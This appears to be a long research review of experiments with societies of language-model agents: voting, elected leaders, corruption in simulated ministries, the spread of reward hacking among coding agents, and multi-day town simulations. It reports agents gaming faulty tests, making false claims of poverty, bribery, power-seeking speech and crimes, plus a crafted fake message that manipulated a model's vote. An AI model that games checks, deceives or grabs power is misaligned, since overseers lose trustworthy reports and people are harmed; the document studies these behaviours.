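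The dictators enacted every removal law that came up, but the success rate rose only to 15.0%, and this increase could be due to chance. They also passed slightly fewer laws than the voting communities, so the result may reflect inactivity as much as concentrated power. Either way, voters' reluctance wasn't the only obstacle to survival.

Most communities under fatal scarcity had a legislature that nobody had closed or corrupted, but it failed to solve the problem. Many of the agents that starved had also broken no law, so it would be wrong to attribute these deaths to institutional collapse or to count them all as misbehavior. In the runs with dictators, dictatorship replaced majority rule from the start, so these runs don't show how agents respond to losing the right to vote after they are used to having it.

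### Elected leaders, bosses and kings

A group can elect a leader to guide it instead of passing laws. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. In each of six cycles, four candidates propose policies for the lake, and the other agents elect one of the candidates. The candidates' personalities range from altruistic (putting the group first) to competitive (trying to outdo the others). The winner sees everyone's catch and reports on it to the group, but can't limit anyone's fishing or impose fines.

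Across 640 simulations, the lake lasted 128.6% longer with elected leaders than with none, and 35.5% longer than with leaders the researchers chose and kept in place. The table shows how many of the six cycles the lake lasted, on average, in two sets of runs where the prompts encouraged honesty.

| Leader | GPT-4o, 8 agents | GPT-4.1, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 5.6 |
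| Fixed, prosocial | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A permanent prosocial leader, who tries to benefit the group without giving up its own share, did better than elections in both sets. The average for permanent leaders is lower because it includes the selfish ones. Elections therefore seem useful mainly because voters can avoid a bad leader. Competitive candidates often received no votes.

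With GPT-4o, a competitive leader was worse for the lake than no leader. The leader alone caught about 35 of the lake's 100 units in a cycle, when an equal sustainable share was about 6, so much of the damage may have come from its own fishing rather than from the example or advice it gave the others.

The benefit of elections may also come partly from the candidates' own fishing. In the eight-agent groups with elections, candidates made up half of each group, and one to three of them had altruistic or prosocial personalities. The groups without leaders had no such agents. The candidates' restraint is less likely to explain the result in the larger groups, where they were a fifth of the population and the gain was bigger.

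In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent an actual advantage over the others. Four agents share a pool worth up to $120, and whatever they leave doubles after each round. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In another version, the king tells the others how much the pool contains and can lie about it.

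Across six models with five runs each, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of runs among equals, 47% under a boss, 23% under a king and 13% under a king who could lie. The effect varied by model. GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run under a boss and under a king who could not lie. GPT-5 did so in every run under a boss but in none under a king.

The kings broke no rule by taking the whole pool. The institution in these games was bad even when it worked as designed, so stricter enforcement would not have saved the pool, and a count of violations would not have revealed the problem.

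False information from an apparent authority can also influence a vote. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to remove an agent when there was plenty of fish. The most effective message was a fake official correction claiming that the lake could not feed everyone and that the agent had consented and would receive support afterward. It raised approval from 3 votes in 40 to 37, so one corrupt source of information could lead a fair voting procedure to remove an innocent member. The search targeted only one model, so others may be harder to fool.

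### Corruption in simulated ministries

In *Law in Silico*, corrupt courts changed how a company and its workers behaved. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) examined whether agents in public office become corrupt themselves. Each agent represents a government body, such as a treasury, a parliament or a supreme court. The agents exchange messages and take actions, and another language model determines the outcomes of those actions.

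The study compares three forms of government, labeled "communist," "socialist" and "us_federal" in the prompts. The first concentrates authority in a small leadership and a central planning agency, with bodies named after Soviet ones. The second has an elected parliament, a mixed economy and a formal role for labor organizations. The third is modeled on the United States federal government, with separate branches and an audit office.

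Gemini 3 Flash judged 28,112 transcript segments for signs of corruption. A run counted as a governance failure if even one segment met the study's thresholds for severity and confidence. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed and, in parentheses, the percentage that contained severe core corruption, such as bribery or theft.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
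| GPT-5 mini | 88 (50) | 30 (10) | 75 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 (10) | 10 (0) | 80 (40) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 (60) | 70 (30) | 90 (50) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100 (70) | 100 (80) | 90 (70) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 (80) | 100 (50) | 100 (100) |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the model, as long as the model doesn't fail nearly everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results support this, with failure rates from 10% to 80% depending on the government. But much of the data comes from models that do fail nearly everywhere, and average failure rates vary more across the six models (43% to 100%) than across the three governments (68% to 89%). The conclusion rests mostly on Claude and GPT-5 mini, which did worst under different governments.

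Each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs. Claude failed in 1 of 10 runs under the socialist government and 8 of 10 under the federal one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4 failures in 10 runs under the communist government can't be reliably distinguished from either result.

A bigger problem is that a single false flag from the judge is enough to make a whole run fail. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, a run of 100 harmless segments would fail 63% of the time. Human reviewers checked 200 segments and agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, while the judge missed about a quarter of the segments that the reviewers considered corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low, which may be true for segments but not necessarily for runs. The thresholds for severity and confidence should reduce false failures, but the reviewers checked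 only whether the judge detected corruption.

Longer transcripts also give the judge more chances to find something. The federal government has 28 agents, the socialist one 23 and the communist one 21, so they may have produced different amounts of text. One of the study's examples of corruption describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers. An agent that mentions such a crime, or invents one as part of the story, has not necessarily committed it.

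The labels could also have influenced the results. Language models are trained on many accounts of corruption in communist countries and may reproduce that pattern. Vedanta and Kumaraguru removed the labels in additional runs with GPT-5 mini and found a broadly similar pattern, but they give no rates. If names such as Politburo remained, they could still have revealed the setting.

Even if the differences are real, their cause is unclear, because the governments also have different economies, ministries and numbers of agents. Vedanta and Kumaraguru attribute the low rates under the socialist government to shared authority and oversight. But the federal government also had these, with a legislature, courts and auditors, and Claude failed most often there.

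None of these governments collapsed. Their courts and parliaments existed from the start and stayed open. Designers may learn something from the study about which arrangements encourage corruption, but an official who takes bribes under a functioning constitution might act differently once it no longer applies.

### Written principles during a crisis

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) puts a simulated government under pressure. Its 17 agents, including legislators, citizens and a prime minister, run on DeepSeek-R1 and have detailed life stories with past traumas, fears and hidden agendas. The simulation lasts ten sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth, along with a rumor that a council member is sending supplies to political allies.

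The researchers report on three versions of the government. The first has a minimal constitution, weak enforcement and unmoderated debate. The second adds a charter to the prompts of legislators and executives, telling them to put public welfare first and let minorities participate. The third keeps the charter and adds an AI mediator that looks for compromises.

Each version received a score on a Power-Preservation Index, based on language about keeping power in the agents' speeches, bills and media reports, such as calls to ban an opposition party or suspend civil liberties. The index averaged 1.85 with the minimal constitution, 0.92 with the charter and 0.45 with the charter and mediator. The agents enacted 2, 6 and 9 policies, respectively. Under the minimal constitution, one legislator threatened to cut funding for colleagues' districts unless they passed a bill.

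These differences are large compared with the variation between runs, though Srinivasan and Patapati used few runs of each version. The index measures only what agents say, and the charter tells them which principles to express. An agent could therefore lower its score by learning to describe a grab for power as serving public welfare. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by what firms produced and found that a written ban made little difference, so better language is weak evidence that agents behave better.

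The experiment also can't show how common power-seeking is among agents in general, because the researchers gave their agents grudges and secret plans and placed them in situations designed to provoke them. The experiment is better evidence that added instructions can counteract earlier ones, at least in what agents say.

The budget and water crises strained the government but left its charter and mediator in place. The published scores cover all ten sessions together, so it is unclear whether conduct worsened after a crisis or recovered before the next one. Removing the mediator just before the water shortage in half the runs would test whether the agents had learned to compromise by themselves.

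### A planned shock to an agent economy

The most ambitious test of a government under stress has been planned but not yet run. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents write laws, software on a public blockchain carries them out, and human owners answer for what their agents do. In the main experiment, 200 agents would share resources and complete joint projects over 200 rounds.

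The plan compares four arrangements, with ten runs of each. The first has no rules, the second states rules only in prompts, the third enforces laws through software, and the fourth adds economic incentives and simulated human oversight. One prediction is that agents will comply more often when software enforces the rules than when prompts merely state them. Comparing the two would help distinguish compliance due to enforcement from compliance due to training and instructions.

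At round 100, three things would happen at once:

- Fifteen hostile agents join, of which ten free-ride and five vote as a secret bloc.
- Twenty agents with high reputations leave.
- Auditors reject a project that the agents had already completed.

The hostile share of the population would rise from 15% to about 23%, assuming none of the departing agents is hostile. The laws and the bodies that apply them would stay in place, so the shock tests whether a working institution can withstand overload and infiltration. If conduct worsened afterward, the experiment could not show which of the three disruptions was responsible. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge this and leave measuring the separate effects to later work.

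In April 2026, AgentCity described its experiments as in progress, with only small five-agent pilot studies completed, and presented all its claims as hypotheses. In September, Rehm noted that AgentCity had still not reported a completed evaluation.

A modest change to the design would test collapse directly. At round 100, the researchers could switch off software enforcement in a randomly chosen half of the runs that had it, without adding or removing any agents. If violations rose only in those runs, the loss of enforcement would be the cause. Restoring enforcement at round 150 would show whether the agents went back to obeying the laws they had written.

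## How one agent's violation spreads to others

After a tribunal stops fining thieves, agents may also see thefts go unpunished, which could lead some to steal who would never have started on their own. Researchers have tested this by showing people or language-model agents a violation and varying what they learn about how others reacted to it.

### What others do and what others approve

The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes a descriptive norm, which is what people in a setting commonly do, from an injunctive norm, which is what they approve of. Bicchieri makes a similar distinction between two kinds of expectation. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the examples of a fashion, which depends only on what people expect others to do, and queuing, which also depends on what they believe others think they should do.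 The two kinds of norm conflict when people commonly do something that most of them condemn.

Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, staged conflicts of this kind on the streets of Groningen. In one of six field experiments, they attached a flyer to every bicycle parked in an alley that had a sign against graffiti and no trash can. When the walls were clean, 33% of the owners littered with the flyer, compared with 69% when graffiti covered the walls. In another experiment, a fence blocked the short way to a car park but left a gap. One sign on the fence prohibited entry, and a second prohibited locking bicycles to it. When bicycles stood near the fence but weren't locked to it, 27% of people stepped through the gap, compared with 82% when the bicycles were locked to the fence. Graffiti also doubled the number of people who stole, according to Live Science's *Graffiti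 Triggers Crime and Littering*.

Keizer and colleagues think that seeing one broken norm weakens people's wish to act appropriately, which makes them more likely to act out of laziness or greed. The people who littered in the alley weren't copying a technique, because graffiti doesn't show anyone how to litter. Less fear of punishment is also an unlikely explanation there, because the city's police generally tolerated littering anyway.

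Later studies support the effect but suggest it is weaker. Torgler (2010), in *Comment on "The Spreading of Disorder"*, criticized parts of the original studies but found the same kind of spread from one norm to another in new data. Volker (2017) repeated and extended the experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighborhoods and found a smaller effect than the original. In *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, 466 people reported die rolls that nobody could check and were paid according to their reports. Those who learned that others had lied then lied more than those who learned nothing. Mercer, Crocetti and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the influence of deviant peers on own deviancy*, found that even a brief encounter with a rule-breaking stranger made young adults break more rules.

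Good conduct can spread too. Keizer later found that seeing street cleaners made passersby more helpful, according to the University of Groningen's *Litter on the streets encourages stealing, street cleaners promote helpfulness* (2010).

### A checker that approves cheating

The largest experiments on how violations spread among language-model agents are about reward hacking, or earning a passing grade by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

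Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from changing the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most of the experiments with labels, software marked a program as accepted if it passed all the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so it accepted programs that cheated to pass and rejected honest ones.

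When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's code and its label. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The teams' instructions included a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so describing how the checker worked was enough to start the cheating.

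Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But nobody had assigned the teams to these two groups. Teams with only honest work may have had problems on which cheating was harder or less tempting, which would explain why they cheated even less than agents with an empty record.

A later experiment avoided this problem by planting the cheats. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

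| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rise in cheating from 7% to 94% therefore seems to have two causes of similar size. Knowing what the checker accepts raises cheating to about 44%, and seeing a teammate's cheat get accepted accounts for most of the rest.

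Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models. It never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

These experiments are good evidence that a corrupt institution can cause misbehavior, because Vaid controlled what was in the record. But the checker was faulty from the start, so the experiments don't show how agents behave when a checker they have learned to trust becomes faulty.

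### After the approval is withdrawn

An operator who discovers the faulty checker could announce that its rulings no longer count. Vaid tested this by adding one line to the record for some agents, saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had received a penalty. Of the agents given that line, 68% still copied the cheating, compared with 96% without it.

News that another company had paid a fine had a much larger effect on some of the purchasing assistants that Okamoto and colleagues tested. This may be because a purchasing assistant could obey the law and still buy toner, while Vaid's agents, if honest, could only fail a test or give up. Conversely, news that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance by 41 percentage points in Nemotron and 28 in Grok. Agents could infer from that news both that others break the rule and that punishment is unlikely,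 so the drop could reflect imitation, weaker deterrence, or both.

Vaid's agents read about the acceptance and its reversal at the same time. The result therefore shows that cheating can spread even through a corrected record, but it does not show whether agents already cheating would stop after a correction.

Competent enforcement also only partly prevented cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels and approved 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A note that the test was known to be faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna.

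Vaid tested whether cheating would outlast the bad example by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. Many agents in the first group had presumably cheated on the first problem themselves, so their own cheating may have influenced them as much as their teammate's.

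When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The habit seems to have depended on the full conversation. An operator might therefore stop most of the carryover by restarting the agents, but the agents would also lose anything else they had learned and not written in their notes.

### Networks and warnings

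Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with no acceptance labels. Each agent saw the code that six neighbors wrote in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work.

On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread of cheating evidently depends on the problem, and two problems are too few to show how often it would happen on other problems.

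Seeing honest teammates fail can also encourage cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing a record of six honest teammates failing the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. In the networks, some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, and this effect may explain some of those cases.

Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings that the test was faulty. With these warnings, cheating in the networks reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

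Warnings did much less once the checker had approved the cheat. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Where the message appears may matter too, since an honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect. In the reputation games, what agents told each other could restrain them when nobody else judged their conduct. Vaid's results suggest that it restrains them far less when an official ruling contradicts it.

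### Permission or technique

Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents saw a teammate's code labeled as accepted and inferred that the group allowed what it did. The best evidence is that changing only the label changed how often agents copied the same code. Many agents also cited the acceptance in their reasoning, though such explanations can leave out the real cause.

Vaid used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission.

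The rival explanation is that agents learned a technique from the record. It contained working code for a cheat that passed, which no honest program could do. This would explain why most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed it had been rejected. It also fits an experiment that varied the code but not the label. Agents copied accepted cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 runs, but copied those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. When agents working alone saw a cheat with no named author, their cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. It rose no further when the cheat was attributed to a teammate whose work had been accepted.

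Both explanations are probably partly right, because changing either the label or the code changed behavior. That would also help explain why the audit had only a weak effect, since it withdrew the approval but left the code visible.

An agent can also break a rule by following a correct precedent too closely. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), agents worked through queues of items, such as refunds, and had to withhold some of them under a rule. Correctly releasing one item made every model tested more likely to release a similar item that it should have withheld. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of this effect. In some models, an exception to a different rule had less than half the effect of a similar item, or even reduced violations. In the Groningen experiments, by contrast, disorder spread easily from one kind of rule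 to another.

Agents don't need to learn a new technique to jaywalk, so learning a method is a less likely explanation when they copy a jaywalker. In Yehia and colleagues' traffic town, simpler agents that were late for a meeting followed a jaywalker about half the time, whichever model they ran on. But the test didn't include late agents that saw nobody cross, so some of the followers might have crossed anyway. With GPT-4o, agents with the PAVE design followed 4% of the time, but this rose to 39% when the rule that blocks illegitimate violations was removed.

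Researchers can test for social pressure more directly by varying whether others can see what an agent does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) compares how often models vote with their peers on named and anonymous ballots. Peers provide the same information in both cases, so any extra agreement on a named ballot suggests that the model is responding to how others might judge it. The same comparison could show whether agents cheat partly to fit in.

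### What a teammate says

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave every agent in a team a different problem, so none could copy another's program. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents of the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each problem came from Ozer and Nti's earlier study and had one test that contradicted the specification. The instructions told agents that three earlier attempts had failed and that they should not discuss their tasks.

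After all three agents had run their tests once, the fourth member of some teams posted that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this. In other teams, it posted that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained why in its report. In the rest, it posted nothing. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated. Each figure for a single model is based on 60 agents.

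| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 63 | 56 | 66 |

Both messages had statistically significant effects in an analysis that compared agents of the same model on the same task. But most of the change came from DeepSeek, and the honest example had the larger effect overall. The cheating teammate had far less influence than an accepted cheat did in Vaid's experiments. Many of the agents would have cheated anyway, and a remark from a teammate carries no official approval.

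The message's effect also depended on when it arrived. About 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed the faulty test on their first run, before the fourth member posted, and none of these agents read the message. DeepSeek and Qwen agents more often tried an honest solution first, so the message reached them while they were still deciding. The Claude agents nearly always read the message and never cheated.

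Agents also adopted a cheating teammate's justification. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal after the teammate's message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Several called it "the team norm," although only one teammate had described doing it. Such claims were rare and hard to classify consistently, but a person who classified a sample without knowing which teams the texts came from found the same pattern.

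Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor reviewed their chat. Ozer and colleagues expected this to reduce posts about the tasks, which the instructions prohibited, but the share of agents that posted them rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to. Judged only by the number of these violations, the monitored teams would look worse, even though their cheating rate was 3 to 8 percentage points lower. That difference comes from an exploratory comparison and could be due to chance.

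The auditor had no clear effect on whether agents reported the cheating teammate. The Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other models in at most 20%. A tribunal that relies on complaints might therefore work in a town of Claude agents but fail in a town of the other models because too few agents would file them.

### Why a cheat spreads in some groups and dies out in others

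Claude models differ in how well they resist a bad example. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests. They then showed these models' passing programs, taken from tasks other than the ones being tested, to agents without this training. After seeing ten examples, many containing a configuration file that made failed tests look like passes, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%. The rate was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

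This nearly reverses Vaid's ranking, in which OpenAI's models copied and Anthropic's did not. The two studies tested different versions of the models, and the form of the cheat also matters. When the examples came from a model that mostly ended the tests early instead, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was only 19%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like ordinary test equipment that an agent might reuse. GPT-5.5's low rate rose to about 25% when its first attempt had failed and it could see the error report.

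Hu and colleagues also tested chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs. On hard tasks, cheating often continued after the original cheater had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common, and the code comments justifying it became more frequent and persuasive. Expelling the first offender may therefore not stop the cheating if its work remains.

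They derived a condition for when cheating grows. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs in circulation are cheats, and an agent reads k of them. The chance that it sees a cheat is about kx. If it sees one, it cheats successfully with probability θ, and if it sees none, it solves the task honestly with probability u. The new agents then produce about kxθ cheats for every u honest solutions, so each generation multiplies the share of cheats by

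R = kθ/u.

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For example, if each agent reads five programs and has a 10% chance of copying a cheat, R is 0.625 when agents can solve 80% of tasks honestly and 2 when they can solve only 25%. In the second case, the share of cheats doubles at first. Cheating therefore spreads more easily when tasks are harder, even if agents are no more willing to cheat, because there is less honest work to learn from.

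Vaid's faulty test is the extreme case. No correct program could pass it, so u was zero and every accepted example that had to pass it was a cheat or an incorrect program. So besides approving cheats, a broken institution can spread violations by hiding honest work.

When agents reviewed code before release, fewer cheats got through, but the reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests. Approval from one faulty institution can therefore weaken another institution that is supposed to check it.

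### When an established norm absorbs the violators

The agents in these coding experiments had little shared history. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tested what happens when violators join a group that has already been cooperating. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four, with 10 tokens each per round. In most versions, they privately reported after each round what contribution they considered typical and what they considered acceptable.

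Agents came to agree more closely on which contribution was typical than on which was acceptable. When an agent's contribution differed from what it considered typical or acceptable, it tended to move toward that amount in the next round, slightly more strongly toward the acceptable amount. Asking agents for these expectations also raised their contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens.

At round 10 or round 20, Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers prompted to consider half the usual contribution acceptable. This immediately lowered both contributions and expectations. The gap between the newcomers and the others almost closed within five rounds of the disruption at round 20, but some of it remained after the one at round 10. The researchers conclude that a longer-established norm is harder to disrupt, and that expectations recover faster than behavior.

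The newcomers started with lower standards but could still change them, so they were easier for groups to absorb than agents that would free-ride regardless. The models were also small or old, and the best known was GPT-4o mini. Groups recovered best when members could discuss how much to contribute before each round.

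## Simulated towns that ran for days or weeks

A group of agents can start copying a violation, or absorb a violator, within a few rounds of a game. In a town that runs for days, agents also have to earn a living, write laws and deal with neighbors who wronged them earlier, any of which can affect whether they follow the rules. These towns most closely resemble the imagined town with its tribunal, but so much changes at once that it is hard to tell what caused what.

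### From Smallville to Artificial Leviathan

Researchers at Stanford University and Google built the first well-known town of language-model agents, Smallville, in 2023. It had 25 residents running on ChatGPT, according to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026). Each agent kept a record of what it saw, looked up the memories that seemed relevant and periodically drew conclusions from them. Smallville had customs but no penalties for breaking them. In the few reported breaches, some agents entered shops after closing time or walked in on someone in a single-person bathroom, apparently because they didn't know the custom.

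Project Sid, which the start-up Altera published in 2024, put more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft for a few hours. In a smaller test, a law required residents to put a fifth of their goods into a common chest at tax time, and they mostly contributed about that much. Other agents campaigned for or against the tax, and the residents then voted on amendments. Where they lowered the rate, they contributed less. Few other studies have changed a law partway through while keeping the same agents. Because one law replaced another, the test shows how agents adjust to a new law but not how they behave without one.

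*Artificial Leviathan*, also from 2024, simulated a society that started with no institution. Its agents could farm, trade or rob each other, and an agent that kept losing fights could submit to a stronger one in return for protection. Robbery was common at first. Eventually every agent submitted to the same ruler, after which robbery fell and trade grew. But the agents decided when to submit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a ruler from the effect of one agent having already beaten the rest.

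### Ten agents and no automatic penalties

In Emergence World, a much longer simulation from the New York company Emergence AI, Akkil and colleagues ran five towns for 15 days each. The towns had the same map, tools, starting conditions and ten characters. Each character had a name and a role, such as Kade the risk researcher or Flora the resource strategist. In each of four towns, a single model played all ten characters. In the fifth, Gemini and Grok played three characters each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini played two each.

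An agent's energy drained constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more in a regular contest where agents described their achievements and voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also ask for gifts or steal. A theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits. Agents could punch each other and set fire to buildings, and a fire closed a building for four hours. The tool descriptions for stealing, punching and arson called these acts illegal or criminal.

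The prompts also gave agents reasons to commit some of these acts. Each agent had a need for influence, which it could satisfy by writing blog posts, getting proposals passed, or punching and intimidating others, although the prompt added that violence was a crime. The role description for Anchor, the conflict mediator, recommended "physical confrontations," and the one for Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, included the instruction to "take what you can."

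At the town hall, agents could propose and vote on laws. A proposal needed support from 70% of all agents, so in a full town the proposer had to win six more votes. A separate language model then carried out whatever passed, which could mean amending the constitution, moving credits or permanently removing an agent. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but the published rules set no automatic penalty for crimes. The towns therefore began without a working tribunal, and agents that wanted one had to create it by vote. Akkil and colleagues list "Self-Governance Without Enforcement" among the research questions in their project summary.

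### Five outcomes

The table combines figures from the paper and the company's blog post. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and fires. Verified deceptions are false statements that a language model flagged and the researchers confirmed against records of credits, votes and actions.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors out of ten | 10 | 10 | 0 (about 4 days) | 0 (within 7 days) | 3 |
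| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Votes | 332, with 98% in favor | Moderate number, 55–85% in favor | Few | None | Many, close to 55% in favor |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The sources disagree on two of these results, though neither difference changes the overall picture. The paper reports that the mixed town had the highest voter participation, while the blog post reports that the Claude town did. ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) gives 204 crimes for the Grok town instead of 183.

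The agents in the GPT-5-mini town made proposals but never voted on any, and they committed only two crimes before they ran out of energy. But they did very little else. Only 23.5% of the buildings had visits from three or more agents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude town. The published violation rate is 0.4% of actions, so if that rate is based on the same two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions altogether. The town shows that agents can leave an institution unused without committing many crimes, but it doesn't show how active agents would behave if nobody used the town hall.

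In the Gemini town, by contrast, agents kept voting, disagreed often enough to suggest real debate, and added 12 articles to the constitution, while crimes accumulated at a fairly steady pace until the end. An active legislature can evidently fail to restrain anyone, which is unsurprising if nobody enforces its laws. The complaint system also had problems. One agent filed a complaint stating that the character Spark had never tried to steal, although the log recorded an attempt.

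All ten Gemini agents survived, so crime on this scale didn't have to destroy a town. They committed 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok agents' 183 crimes would give the same average if all ten had lived for four days. Some probably died sooner, which would make their true rate somewhat higher, but the difference seems too small to explain why one population survived and the other died out.

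Poor energy management may explain more of the deaths than misbehavior does. The Grok agent playing Mira announced that it was dying and begged for one credit while it held about 15, and it never recharged. The GPT-5-mini agents died even though there was almost no crime in their town. The Grok agents' thefts and punches may have hastened some deaths, but a population's extinction is weak evidence that misbehavior caused it.

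### Order and dishonesty in the Claude town

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a system of trust scores. They committed no crimes during the simulation. The laws can't have produced the restraint the agents showed before passing them, so training and the prompt's prohibitions are more likely explanations. The 98% approval rate suggests that the votes rarely settled a disagreement.

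All 18 verified deceptions in this town were false claims of poverty. An agent would tell one neighbor after another that it had no credits and would shut down without help, when it still had some according to the credit records. The count overstates how often this happened, because the researchers counted a claim sent to five neighbors as five deceptions. They set aside another 11 flagged statements from two planned experiments in which agents spread falsehoods to test how others would respond. All 29 statements came from about six episodes.

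Agents in the Claude town also had more time to lie. Their 18 deceptions come to 0.12 per agent per day, compared with about 0.1 in the Grok town. The Grok town's four deceptions were also all false claims of poverty. The classifier may have missed other lies, particularly in the Gemini town, where eight flagged statements couldn't be checked against any record.

Even so, the contrast between the Claude agents' lack of crimes and their repeated fraud is striking. The tools for punching, stealing and arson each came with a warning that the act was criminal, but the messaging tool did not. The agents may have been following explicit prohibitions more than avoiding harm to their neighbors. It is unclear whether lying broke a rule, because Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts in one place but elsewhere define their deception measure as covering acts that break no explicit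 rule.

### Crime began before the fires

Agents set fire to the police station in the Grok town and the mixed town, and in the mixed town they also burned the town hall. Press accounts treated these fires as central. Shaastra (2026), a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reported that the agents in one town turned to crime, set fire to the police station and went extinct. If losing these buildings caused the disorder, crime should have risen after they burned.

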